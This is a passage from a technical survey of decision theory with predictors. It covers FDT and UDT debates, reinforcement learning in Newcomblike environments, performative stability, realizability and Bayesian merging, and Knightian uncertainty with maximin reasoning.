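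Defenders reply that the example starts after the agent has seen the bomb and leaves out how uncertain that outcome was beforehand. Almost no one with a policy of taking Left ever sees a bomb, so the policy should be judged by its results across all cases, not by this one. If the Predictor never made mistakes, an agent that takes Left on seeing a bomb could not be in the situation at all. Some defenders add that the agent can't be sure it isn't a simulation run by the Predictor. If it is, taking Left ensures that the real box is empty.

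The appeal to simulation changes the example, because an agent that might be a simulation is no longer certain of its payoffs, and CDT could then recommend Left as well. Schwarz rejects a similar move in a blackmail case, where a defender suggested that the victim might be hypothetical. He answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could change that. The argument from policies is more consistent, but it means choosing Left despite the bomb. MacAskill's opponents agree that the agent will die and that paying $100 would have saved it, but they deny that the decision should be judged by that outcome.

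A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, keeps these recommendations but gives a different reason for them. It treats taking Left or paying Omega as something like cooperating with one's past self, which it considers separate from decision theory. This makes the recommendations easier to understand, since people do keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them. But the agents in these cases never made a promise, and a follower of CDT will ask why wishing they had made one gives them a reason to act as if they had.

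### Do agents that follow FDT get more of what they want?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by its results. They accept that no theory can win everywhere, since someone could always reward CDT users and punish FDT users. They claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in *fair* problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem counts as fair because the Predictor punishes two-boxers, whatever their reasons. But they admit that fairness is hard to define. Suppose a game punishes everyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent. The outcome depends only on behaviour, but that agent will always lose.

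Their strongest example against CDT is a version of Death in Damascus in which Death is a perfect predictor and travelling to Aleppo costs $1,000. An agent that follows FDT stays in Damascus, since it will die in either town and may as well save the money. Under one deliberational version of CDT, the agent settles at a probability of 50.05 percent for staying and 49.95 percent for fleeing. If someone offers this agent, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict, tossing it would give a 50 percent chance of survival, which is worth $500,000. The agent refuses because it treats Death's location as independent of its choice, and so calculates that it already has a 50 percent chance. Schwarz doesn't think CDT, properly spelled out, gives the wrong answer in cases like these. Most readers, though, will find refusing the coin at least as bad as anything FDT recommends in the bomb case.

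Schwarz replies that "doing better" can mean two things. An agent facing a blackmailer who wants $1 to keep a ruinous secret does far better by paying, as CDT recommends. Agents known to follow FDT do better over a lifetime because blackmailers mostly leave them alone. He grants the second point, but thinks it is relevant to an engineer's choice of what kind of agent to build, not to a victim's decision about what to do. The engineer could also build a CDT agent that is too proud to submit to blackmail, or one that cares about its twin and so cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma.

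Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT seems to make its followers worse off. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might well not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So FDT recommends having children, and generation after generation is miserable. A commenter answered that if the dependence were perfect, the family could never have started, because its first member had no father whose choice mattered. Schwarz replied that he meant the dependence to be imperfect, and that he could see no statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better.

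The best policy can depend on details of the Predictor that the usual story leaves out. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) considers agents that choose at random. Let p be the probability that the agent takes both boxes, and q(p) the probability that the Predictor leaves the box empty for such an agent. The expected winnings are:

1,000p + 1,000,000 × (1 − q(p))

If q always rises more slowly than 0.001 times p, always two-boxing is best, as CDT recommends. If it always rises faster, always one-boxing is best, as EDT recommends. Otherwise, a mixture can be best. Suppose a lenient Predictor runs two independent simulations of the agent and leaves the box empty only if the agent two-boxes in each, so that q(p) = p². The best policy is then to two-box with probability 1 in 2,000, which earns an average of 25 cents more per game than always one-boxing. So neither one-boxing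 nor two-boxing is the best policy against every predictor.

### A prior for every situation

An agent that follows UDT judges its policy by its prior, and what it later observes doesn't change that judgement. The prior therefore matters much more than it does for an ordinary Bayesian, who can start with poor probabilities and let evidence correct them. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* illustrated this with No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent's prior gives No-mega probability p and Omega 1 − p, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000p. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. An agent whose prior put p at one half would refuse even after meeting Omega and seeing no sign of No-mega.

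Other readers replied that No-mega is no more likely than an opposite being that rewards payers, so the two cancel out. That is a reasonable belief, but it is a claim about which prior to have, and UDT doesn't supply one. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where even the coin's probability of one-half comes from, since the coin has already landed by the time the agent hears of the game. The agent must decide which earlier state of ignorance to reason from. This choice is harder if Omega uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin. An agent that can calculate the digit has to reason as if it couldn't, and it isn't clear how much other mathematics it should also set aside. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to handle this kind of uncertainty and called the general problem open.

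The number of policies is another obstacle. An agent that makes ten yes-or-no observations and then chooses between two acts can meet 1,024 histories, so it has 2¹⁰²⁴ policies to compare, more than 10³⁰⁸. Dai's original rule avoids this comparison by considering only the input that the agent has actually received. The agent must still estimate what its answer would do in every world with nonzero prior probability.

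An embedded agent's prior may also leave out the true world, in which case the agent compares policies without considering how they would do there. It may still act differently after different observations, but only in ways that looked useful in the worlds its prior included.

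## What does a learning agent do when its environment predicts it?

In the examples so far, the agent knows how the Predictor fills the boxes before it chooses. It could instead start without knowing this, play the game many times and learn from what it wins. *Reinforcement learning* is the branch of computer science that studies such agents. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to get more reward later. An *episode* is one complete run of the task, such as one game with the boxes. The agent's *regret* is the total reward the best policy would have earned over the same episodes, minus the total the agent earned. A good learner makes fewer mistakes as it goes on, so its average regret per episode shrinks towards zero.

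*Value-based* learners keep an estimate Q(a) of the reward that follows each act a. In a game like Newcomb's, the agent takes a, receives a reward r, and updates the estimate:

new Q(a) = (1 − α) × old Q(a) + α × r

The learning rate α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, an estimate of 500 rises to 550 after a reward of 1,000. The agent usually takes the act with the highest estimate, but it must also *explore* the others, or it might never discover that it had underrated one. An *ε-greedy* agent takes the best-looking act with probability 1 − ε and a different one otherwise. A *softmax* agent gives every act some probability, and higher-rated acts more. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly it favours them, and the agent usually lowers the temperature over time. Neither kind of agent needs a theory of causation or a concept of a Predictor.

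### Newcomb's problem, repeated

Whether a learning agent comes to take one box depends on what the Predictor forecasts. Suppose the agent chooses randomly each time, taking one box with probability p.

If the Predictor foresees the result of all or nearly all draws, one-boxing pays far more on average, so an agent that tries each option for a while will settle on one box. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, shows more generally that an agent that faces a series of Newcomblike problems, and always does what has worked best in similar ones, ends up following EDT. This is because the average reward after an act estimates the expected reward given that act, which is the quantity EDT maximizes.

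Now suppose the Predictor knows p but can't foresee the draw, and puts the million in the box with probability p. One-boxing then pays 1,000,000p on average, and two-boxing pays 1,000,000p + 1,000.

| Probability of one-boxing (p) | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | The agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **0.9** | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
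| **0.5** | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| **0.1** | $100,000 | $101,000 | $100,900 |
| **0** | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent does best by always taking one box. But a value-based learner compares acts under its current policy, so it compares the two payoffs within a single row of the table, and in every row two-boxing pays $1,000 more. The agent therefore takes both boxes a little more often, which moves it down the table, and the same comparison keeps pushing it further down until it earns only $1,000 a game.

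With these amounts the drift would be slow, though an agent that played enough games would still complete it. At p = 0.9 the box is empty one time in ten, which makes the winnings vary so much that the agent would need about 180,000 games of each kind before the typical error in its comparison fell to $1,000.

The regret of an agent that always takes both boxes depends on the comparison. If the boxes stay as the Predictor filled them, the agent has no regret, because one-boxing would have paid less in every game. Compared with a policy of always one-boxing, it loses $999,000 a game. Two-boxers and one-boxers have disagreed since 1969 about which comparison to make.

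In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (NeurIPS 2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues use the version in which the Predictor knows only p. They think this version is more realistic for AI, because a program can choose at least pseudo-randomly, while anyone who has its source code may know the probabilities. Nozick's stricter Predictor left the box empty for anyone who chose at random. An agent that never stopped exploring would never receive the million from that Predictor, so it would learn to take both boxes even sooner.

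### Newcomblike decision processes

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of acts, a function T(s, a) that gives the probabilities of the next state after act a in state s, and a function R that gives the reward. Bell and colleagues define a *Newcomblike decision process* by adding the agent's policy π to both functions, so that they become T(s, a, π) and R(s, a, s′, π), where s′ is the next state. Two agents can then take the same act in the same state and get different results because one of them was more likely to take it.

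Their everyday example is a self-driving car. Suppose a car chooses at random each morning between a careful and an aggressive style of driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day, and the careful days probably turn out better because the reduction in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. If the manufacturer then makes every car careful, other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start cutting them off. Journeys get even longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

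*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) generalises Newcomblike decision processes by letting the environment run copies of the agent in any hypothetical situation. In a Newcomblike decision process, the hypothetical situations can differ from the real one only in the latest observation. In one of the paper's examples, the environment works out at each step what the agent would do if its history were the same except that every reward so far had been zero.

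Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one whose acts still look best to an agent that is following it. Their theorem assumes that in the long run the agent takes only the acts it rates highest, and that if its policy settles, its estimates become accurate for that policy. If some other act were better under the settled policy, the agent's estimates would eventually reflect this and its behavior would change. Standard learning methods satisfy the second assumption if the agent never stops exploring, its learning rates are suitable, and the environment's response varies continuously with the policy.

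When the Predictor knows only p, always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy, so it is the only one such a learner can settle on. Other problems have several ratifiable policies, some worse than others. Suppose two copies of an agent each get 2 when both choose A, 1 when both choose B, and nothing when they differ. Always choosing B is ratifiable because an agent that has settled on B gains nothing by trying A while its copy still chooses B.

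A ratifiable policy can also be far worse than the best one. Let x be the probability that an agent takes the first of two acts. In another of their examples, the average rewards are:

- first act: 1 − 100(x − ½)²
- second act: −100(x − ½)²

The best policy takes the first act with probability 0.505 and gets an average reward of about 0.5. But the first act's reward is always 1 higher than the second's, so a learning agent takes it more and more often. If the agent ends up always taking the first act, its reward is −24.

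An agent that stops exploring can avoid this. Without continued exploration, Bell and colleagues can show only that all the acts the agent still takes must pay equally well. Any policy of always doing the same thing meets that condition, including always one-boxing. So an agent that settled on one box early and never tried both again could keep winning the million, because it would not have found out that two-boxing pays $1,000 more.

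### Learners that never settle

Every Newcomblike decision process that responds continuously to the agent's policy has at least one ratifiable policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. When Death knows only the agent's probabilities, the one ratifiable policy in Death in Damascus is to go to each town with probability one half. An ε-greedy agent always favours one town, so it can't settle on that policy. It can't settle on any other policy either, because Death is more likely to be in whichever town it favours. Once the agent explores very little, Death nearly always finds it, although choosing by coin toss would save it half the time.

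Softmax agents can choose each town equally often, and Bell and colleagues tested them on a variant in which the reward is 10 for surviving in either town, 5 for dying in Aleppo and 0 for dying in Damascus. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. Each run lasted 5,000 rounds, and the temperature after n rounds was n^(−k), so a larger k meant faster cooling. They did 20,000 runs for each of a range of k values, and 510,000 for each of several closely spaced values between 0.5 and 0.55. The agents reliably found the best policy when the temperature fell slowly enough, but when it fell too fast, they often stopped exploring before they had learned to randomize between the towns.

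Slow cooling doesn't always help. The same paper describes a three-act problem in which the only ratifiable policy chooses each act with probability one third. When a softmax agent gets close to this policy, what it learns moves it away again, and its policy almost surely never converges.

Even if an agent's policy keeps changing, the proportion of the time it spends on each act may converge. Bell and colleagues prove that when this happens to an agent such as ε-greedy in a game with a single state, any acts that it keeps taking a fixed share of the time must each earn the same reward when the agent always takes that act. Such an agent therefore cannot alternate forever, in fixed proportions, between spells of one-boxing and spells of two-boxing, because always one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and always two-boxing pays $1,000.

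Sometimes the proportions don't seem to settle either. Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chooses each move with the same probability as the agent, and a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. If the agent has mostly played rock, paper looks best, and once it has mostly played paper, scissors looks best. In each of five runs, an ε-greedy agent kept switching moves and stayed with each for longer and longer. The researchers think the proportions never settle, but they haven't proved it. They don't conclude that value-based learning is useless against predictors, since most of a self-driving car's surroundings respond only to what it does. They hope to extend the method so that it can detect and correct these failures.

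### When exploring gives the wrong answer

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that never takes the $10 can hold an absurd belief about what would happen if it did. Exploration is the obvious remedy, since an agent that occasionally takes the $10 will learn what happens when it does. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. If it could, it might treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. They suggest a rule that makes the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure which action it will take.

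Exploration fails as a remedy when something else in the environment predicts the agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. Like everyone in its world, it sometimes explores. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants somebody who wouldn't steal even if they thought they could get away with it. If the agent steals once as a random experiment, the interviewer may not have foreseen the theft, or may see no point in punishing a single lapse. The agent then keeps both the job and the goods, and learns that stealing leads to a good outcome. But if it made a habit of stealing, the interviewer would foresee this and wouldn't hire it.

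The agent accurately records what happens when an honest agent steals once, but it needs to know what happens to an agent that steals regularly. The random test of careful driving has the same problem. So does each experiment in which an agent that nearly always takes one box tries taking both, because the million is there as a result of the agent's usual behaviour.

An agent could experiment with whole policies instead. If it always took one box for a thousand games and always took both for the next thousand, it would average $1,000,000 in the first series and $1,000 in the second. This works only if the Predictor responds to the policy the agent is currently following. A Predictor that knew about the whole experiment might respond to the experiment instead. Most problems also have vastly more policies than acts, so the agent can't try them all. Bell and colleagues mention recent methods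 that learn to estimate the value of a policy directly, but say it remains to be seen how practical they are.

### Stable policies and optimal ones

Researchers in *performative reinforcement learning* study similar problems, such as a recommendation system that changes what its users want or a system that directs traffic and changes which roads are congested. A policy is *performatively stable* if it is the best one for the environment it brings about. It is *performatively optimal* if no other policy would earn more once each policy's effect on the environment is included. When the Predictor knows only p, always taking both boxes is stable and always taking one box is optimal.

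According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all work on performative reinforcement learning until recently aimed at stable policies, which might not be optimal. The usual method is to observe how the environment responds to the current policy, find the best policy for that environment, deploy it and repeat. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that used this method and started by always taking one box would find the million there, switch to taking both boxes after a single step, and never get the million again. The 2025 paper instead looks for an algorithm that reaches the optimal policy. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that methods with this aim need extra assumptions about the learning problem.

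Mandal asks how close an agent can get to stability when the environment may react to it in any way, including abruptly. He measures the gap between what the agent earned and what it could have earned by deviating while the environment kept responding to the policies the agent actually used. In Newcomb's problem the gap is $1,000 × p, where p is the probability that the agent takes one box. The gap is $1,000 for an agent that always takes one box and zero for an agent that always takes both, so an agent that eliminates the gap gives up the $1 million.

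There are two ways to measure the gap in environments with many states. The *local* gap weights each state by how often the agent's own policy reaches it. Mandal's algorithm shrinks this gap in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, whatever the environment does. The *global* gap also gives full weight to states that only the deviating policy would reach. Mandal describes an environment in which no policy or random mixture of policies brings the global gap close to zero, even though the local gap can be exactly zero.

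Other recent work gives the agent a model to plan with. Meulemans and colleagues object that ordinary reinforcement learning repeats what worked in the past, while an environment full of other learners keeps changing. Their agents predict themselves as well as their environment. If such an agent's hypotheses include the true world, with the agent in it, its predictions become accurate even though the future differs from the past. A group of these agents approaches a state in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with the others'. The guarantee depends on the true world being among the agent's hypotheses, which an agent smaller than its world can't normally expect.

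Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested a program on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The Predictor read the program's probabilities and forecast its choice with an accuracy between 50 and 100 percent. The program followed the best policy in each case, one-boxing when the accuracy was above 55 percent and two-boxing when it was below. But it was given the payoffs and the Predictor's accuracy at the start, and it compared whole policies, so its success doesn't show that an agent could learn the same policy by trial and error.

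### Does a one-shot problem still need an answer?

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, thinks both philosophers and MIRI's researchers have approached decision theory the wrong way. In the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), she objects that they give the agent a finished model of the world, such as a causal graph, and ask only how it should act. A real agent must have learned that the Predictor is reliable, and what it can learn determines which kinds of model make sense. She argues that any reinforcement learner that plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly will end up one-boxing "simply because one-boxing gives it the money". It learns a model in which taking one box makes the money appear, and it acts the same way whether or not that influence is physical.

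Another commenter, Chris Leong, replied that we can use a simplified model without believing it, just as we can use calculus to find the volume of a sphere without believing that space is infinitely divisible. That is a fair defence of studying agents that already know the rules, provided the simplification doesn't change the answer. But the same learner takes one box in one repeated version of Newcomb's problem and both boxes in the other, so the simplification may change the answer.

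They also show that Kosoy's claim about reinforcement learning is too broad. It holds when the Predictor foresees each act, but not when the Predictor responds to the agent's probabilities. She said later in the same discussion that the second kind is harder to deal with, because an agent can't easily learn from experience what the Predictor is responding to. She thought the agent could still learn about such a Predictor by using *incomplete models*, which describe only some features of the world, and that these models would also let the agent learn to refuse to pay in a repeated version of XOR blackmail.

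Kosoy considered counterfactual mugging even harder, because she didn't see how any agent could learn from experience that Omega responds to what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. If the agent could publicly commit to paying, it could at least observe that commitments bring rewards. Abram Demski worried that an agent might make a foolish commitment before it knew enough and suffer for it permanently. Kosoy answered that commitments should expire. She added that she wasn't convinced every sophisticated agent should be able to solve this problem.

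Demski agreed that learning and decision theory belong together, and that a learner will take one box against a perfect Predictor. His objection concerned weaker Predictors. Suppose a Predictor fills the box whenever the agent took one box in the previous game. One-boxing then costs the agent $1,000 now but gains it $1,000,000 in the next game, so it is worthwhile for any agent that values a dollar in the next game at more than a tenth of a cent today.

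This reason for one-boxing depends entirely on later games, so it doesn't apply in the last one. If the Predictor can foresee that the agent will take both boxes in the last game, it will leave the opaque box empty whatever the agent did before. One-boxing in the second-to-last game then gains nothing either, and the same reasoning can apply to many earlier games. Demski pointed out that an agent known to one-box would do better overall, even if it never expected to meet another predictor.

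Kosoy replied that an agent which cares little about the future is right to take both boxes. She also asked how an agent could know that a Predictor would be right the first time they met. If it knew this from meeting many other predictors, it would already have learned that one-boxing earns more. This is a good answer for an agent with relevant experience, but it leaves the dispute open for agents without any.

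Demski suggested that such an agent, before playing once against a slower Predictor that can read its code, could spend part of its thinking time practising on smaller problems of the same kind. It might notice that it does better when it decides early, while the Predictor can still follow its reasoning. Kosoy found this fairly reasonable and sketched a version in which the Predictor simulates the agent and succeeds as long as the agent runs no computation too demanding for the Predictor to copy. The agent can learn that the Predictor cooperates if the agent also cooperates and keeps its computations easy to copy, but this still takes many rounds. An agent that plays only once, with no time to practise, has to rely on its initial beliefs.

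## Why might an agent need uncertainty without probabilities?

An agent that has to rely on its initial beliefs is better off if experience will correct them. A theorem gives a condition under which this happens for Bayesian agents. The agent starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment, each of which gives probabilities for everything it might observe. It assigns each hypothesis ν a prior weight w(ν) and predicts with their weighted average, ξ. After each observation, it raises the weights of hypotheses that made the observation likely and lowers the others. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment, μ, is on the list with a weight above zero. Game theorists say such a prior contains a *grain of truth*.

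David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, under this assumption, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities. Meulemans and colleagues state the result using *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that ξ and μ assign to the same future event. With probability 1, this distance shrinks to zero as the agent gains experience, even in an environment that keeps changing.

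A short calculation shows why a small prior weight is enough. After data x, the weight of the true environment μ is w(μ) × μ(x)/ξ(x). No weight can exceed 1, so however long the agent lives, the probability μ(x) of the data under the true environment is at most 1/w(μ) times the agent's own probability ξ(x). With AIXI's weights, that factor is about a thousand if the true environment is a 10-bit program and about a million if it is a 20-bit program. On a logarithmic scale, which is often used to measure prediction errors, the bound for the 20-bit program is only twice as large.

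The theorem covers only what happens under the policy the agent follows. The agent's beliefs about what would happen if it acted differently can stay wrong forever, as they did in the five-and-ten problem.

### A learner that never settles

Without realizability, the predictions may never become accurate. Suppose a learner watches coin flips and assumes that the coin has some fixed bias, with every bias equally likely. After h heads in N flips, it assigns probability (h + 1)/(N + 2) to heads on the next flip, following Laplace's rule of succession.

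If the coin has a fixed bias, this probability converges to it. If heads and tails strictly alternate, it converges to 1/2, which is the right overall frequency, although the learner doesn't detect the alternation. But suppose the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on.

| Flips so far | Run just finished | Learner's probability of heads | Next run |
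|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 head | 0.67 | 2 tails |
| **3** | 2 tails | 0.40 | 4 heads |
| **7** | 4 heads | 0.67 | 8 tails |
| **15** | 8 tails | 0.35 | 16 heads |
| **31** | 16 heads | 0.67 | 32 tails |
| **63** | 32 tails | 0.34 | 64 heads |

At the end of each run, the learner gives a probability of about two-thirds to the outcome that is about to stop coming up. After 31 flips it has seen 21 heads and 10 tails, so it keeps favouring heads through the next 11 tails. It is wrong for about the first third of every run, and the runs keep getting longer. It also grows more confident. After about a million flips it is practically certain that the coin lands heads one time in three, and a million heads later it is practically certain that the coin lands heads two times in three.

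Adding the right hypothesis would fix this quickly. Suppose the learner had given the doubling pattern a prior probability of one in a million instead of zero, which updating can never raise. The first 31 flips are more than a billion times more likely under that pattern than under a fixed bias of unknown size, so by then the learner would favour the pattern by more than a thousand to one.

### Why predictors make this likely

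No learner that a computer can run gives positive prior weight to every computable world. For any such learner, imagine a world in which the next flip is always the outcome the learner gives the lower probability, or heads if the probabilities are equal. The learner never gives the actual outcome a probability above 1/2. If this world had positive prior weight, merging would push those probabilities towards 1, so its weight must be zero. The world is computable and not especially complicated, since a program can produce it by running the learner before each flip and applying this rule. It therefore contains a model of the learner, as Newcomb's Predictor may.

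An agent is also too small to hold an exact model of a Predictor that contains an exact model of the agent. Kosoy described this limit in terms of computing in an interview on Filan's podcast about AI alignment research. An agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so each must take less computing than the agent itself. Kosoy concludes that Bayesian agents hold a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity. They give this belief probability 1, so no evidence can change it.

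An agent can sometimes do well without an exact model. A Predictor may be very complicated inside and still behave simply, which is why AIXI can cope with a perfect Predictor in the original problem. The agent runs into trouble when the Predictor responds to something that no simple rule captures, such as the details of how the agent reasons. The agent's prior probably leaves out the true world, as Kosoy argues, but how much this harms the agent depends on the Predictor.

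### Knight, Ellsberg and sets of probabilities

If an agent knows that its hypotheses may all be false, it might try to avoid using precise probabilities. Economists discussed this kind of uncertainty long before anyone applied it to predictors. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure with probabilities, from uncertainty, which they can't and which is now called *Knightian uncertainty*. Betting on a roulette wheel is risky in his sense. Having Knightian uncertainty about a claim is different from giving it a probability of 1/2, because an agent that assigns a probability has already settled how it would bet.

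Daniel Ellsberg used the distinction between known and unknown probabilities to challenge Savage's theory in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 balls, all red or black, in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer to bet on the known urn, whether they are betting on red or on black. No single probability fits both preferences. If p is the probability of drawing red from the unknown urn, the preference about red requires p < 1/2, and the preference about black requires 1 − p < 1/2.

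A *credal set* can represent these preferences. It is a set of probability distributions that is closed (it includes its limit points) and convex (it includes every mixture of its members). It is convex because an agent that considers two distributions possible, and has no view about which is likelier, should also consider their mixtures possible. For the unknown urn, the set includes every probability of red from 0 to 1. If the agent learns that at most 25 of the 100 balls are red, the set shrinks to the probabilities from 0 to 0.25.

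The agent then needs a rule for choosing. Under *maximin expected utility*, it works out the lowest expected utility each option could have over the credal set and takes the option for which this is highest:

max over options a of [ min over P in the credal set of E_P(utility of a) ]

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule its standard foundation in 1989 by showing which axioms about preferences lead to it. They weakened one of the usual axioms about mixing gambles and added one called uncertainty aversion. It requires that an agent indifferent between two gambles must consider tossing a fair coin to choose between them at least as good as either gamble. With the unknown urn, a bet on either red or black could be hopeless, but an agent that tosses a coin to choose its colour wins half the time, whatever is in the urn.

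Ellsberg's other urn illustrates the rule. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Suppose a winning bet pays $90.

| Bet | Expected winnings | Lowest expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| **Red** | $30 | $30 |
| **Black** | $0 to $60 | $0 |
| **Red or yellow** | $30 to $90 | $30 |
| **Black or yellow** | $60 | $60 |

Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". These preferences violate Savage's Sure Thing Principle, because the second choice only adds yellow to both bets. Maximin recommends both preferred bets.

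Filan asked Kosoy why an agent should keep a set of distributions when it could average them into one. She answered with a world made of an endless string of bits. One hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is zero, with the odd-numbered bits left open. The corresponding set contains every distribution that meets this condition, including some that no computer could calculate. An average over the set also assigns probabilities to the odd-numbered bits. If it treats them as fair coin flips, for example, the agent will be more than 99 percent sure that between 450 and 550 of the first thousand odd-numbered bits are ones, although it had no grounds for any view about them. In infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis is such a set, and the agent can learn which sets the world belongs to.

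### A bet against Omega

A betting game shows how a predictor can exploit an agent that uses precise probabilities. Omega will ask the agent one of two yes-or-no questions, A or B. The agent thinks yes and no are equally likely for each question, and that the two answers are independent. It can bet on yes, bet on no or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega knows both answers and can predict how the agent would bet on each question before choosing which to ask.

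Suppose the agent is Bayesian and assumes its bet has no connection with the true answer. Either bet then has an expected value of 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05, so the agent bets. Say it would bet on yes both times.

| True answers | Omega asks | Result of betting on yes |
|---|---|---|
| **A yes, B yes** | Either | Wins $1.10 |
| **A yes, B no** | B | Loses $1 |
| **A no, B yes** | A | Loses $1 |
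| **A no, B no** | Either | Loses $1 |

Each row has probability 1/4, so the agent's average result is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475. The same thing happens with any other pair of bets, because the agent is right about both questions only a quarter of the time.

The agent would still bet if it had different probabilities, as long as they don't vary with its bet. For any question, either yes or no has a probability of at least 1/2, so at least one bet looks worth five cents or more. Keeping records may not help either. After losing most of its bets on yes, the agent may conclude that Omega prefers questions whose answer is no, and switch to betting on no. Omega foresees the switch and starts asking questions whose answer is yes.

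A maximin agent can use a credal set in which each row of the table has probability 1/4 but Omega may choose its question in any way at all. Before Omega asks anything, the agent compares its policies by their lowest expected values:

- betting on both questions: −$0.475
- betting on one question and declining the other: −$0.50
- declining both: $0

Betting on only one question is slightly worse than betting on both, because Omega can ask that question exactly when the agent would get it wrong. The maximin agent therefore declines both.

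This depends on Omega foreseeing every bet. If the agent had a fair coin that Omega couldn't predict, it could bet on yes after heads and no after tails. It would then win half the time whatever Omega asked, for an expected profit of five cents. A maximin agent would use the coin. A Bayesian agent that thought yes and no equally likely would see no advantage in using it, much like the CDT agent in Damascus that refuses to pay a dollar for such a coin.

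The game resembles a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Bayesians often use Dutch books to argue that someone's beliefs are irrational. This game is weaker evidence of irrationality, because the agent wins a quarter of the time and almost anyone can lose money to an opponent who already knows the answers.

### What the Bayesian has to believe to escape

The Bayesian can avoid this problem by dropping the assumption that its bet and the true answer to Omega's question are unconnected. It can believe that if it bets on yes, the answer is no with probability 3/4, and that if it bets on no, the answer is yes with probability 3/4. Either bet then has an expected value of −$0.475, so the agent declines both.

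One difficulty with this belief is familiar from Newcomb's problem. The agent treats its bet as evidence about the answer to Omega's question, even though Omega has already asked the question and the answer is already true or false. An agent that follows CDT can't do this. Even if it knows exactly how Omega chooses questions, it will always find a bet that seems worth at least five cents. Agents that follow EDT already reason this way. They don't have to suppose that their bets change the answers, because the bet and Omega's choice of question both depend on the agent's policy.

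The other drawback is that the agent needs a hypothesis about how Omega would respond to each policy. With two questions there are nine policies, because the agent can bet on yes, bet on no or decline for each. With ten questions there are 59,049. A simple rule may cover them all, such as "Omega asks a question that the agent will get wrong whenever there is one". But the agent must have thought of this rule, and it must be true. If Omega follows a rule that the agent's prior leaves out, the agent may keep losing.

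The maximin agent needs probabilities only for the answers. But it also turns down an Omega that picks its questions at random, and so gives up five cents a game. Critics of worst-case reasoning object to this kind of caution.

### A Bayesian who knows that the Predictor knows more

A Bayesian agent without an exact model of the Predictor may still know how much better informed the Predictor is. Hoang (2020) bases an analysis on this in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*. He separates the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that makes decisions, so the agent can be uncertain about what it will do. The Predictor starts with the agent's prior and has all of the agent's data and more. It calculates a probability ω that the agent will one-box, and puts the million in the opaque box with that probability.

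Let p be the agent's own probability that it will one-box, and let σ² be the variance of ω as the agent sees it, which measures how far the Predictor's forecast is likely to be from p. Hoang derives:

- P(box full | agent one-boxes) = p + σ²/p
- P(box full | agent two-boxes) = p − σ²/(1 − p)

The difference between them is σ²/(p(1 − p)). If the transparent box holds r and the opaque box may hold R, one-boxing has the higher conditional expected payoff when

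r/R < σ²/(p(1 − p))

and the two options are equal when the sides are equal. With $1,000 and $1,000,000, the left side is 0.001. Suppose p is 0.5. If the agent expects the Predictor's figure to be either 0.49 or 0.51, the right side is 0.0004, and the agent should take both boxes. If it expects either 0.4 or 0.6, the right side is 0.04. One-boxing then raises the expected contents of the opaque box by $40,000, which is well worth giving up $1,000 for.

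If the Predictor knows nothing that the agent doesn't, σ² is zero and two-boxing is better. If the Predictor is almost certain about what the agent will do while the agent remains unsure, the right side is close to 1 and one-boxing is better. This may explain part of the dispute over Newcomb's problem, because people disagree about whether anyone could know their choice better than they do.

The formula needs p to be strictly between 0 and 1, for the same reason that EDT needed uncertainty in the five-and-ten problem. It also relies on the shared prior and on the Predictor having more data. Hoang expects a similar pattern when each side knows things the other doesn't, but has no proof.

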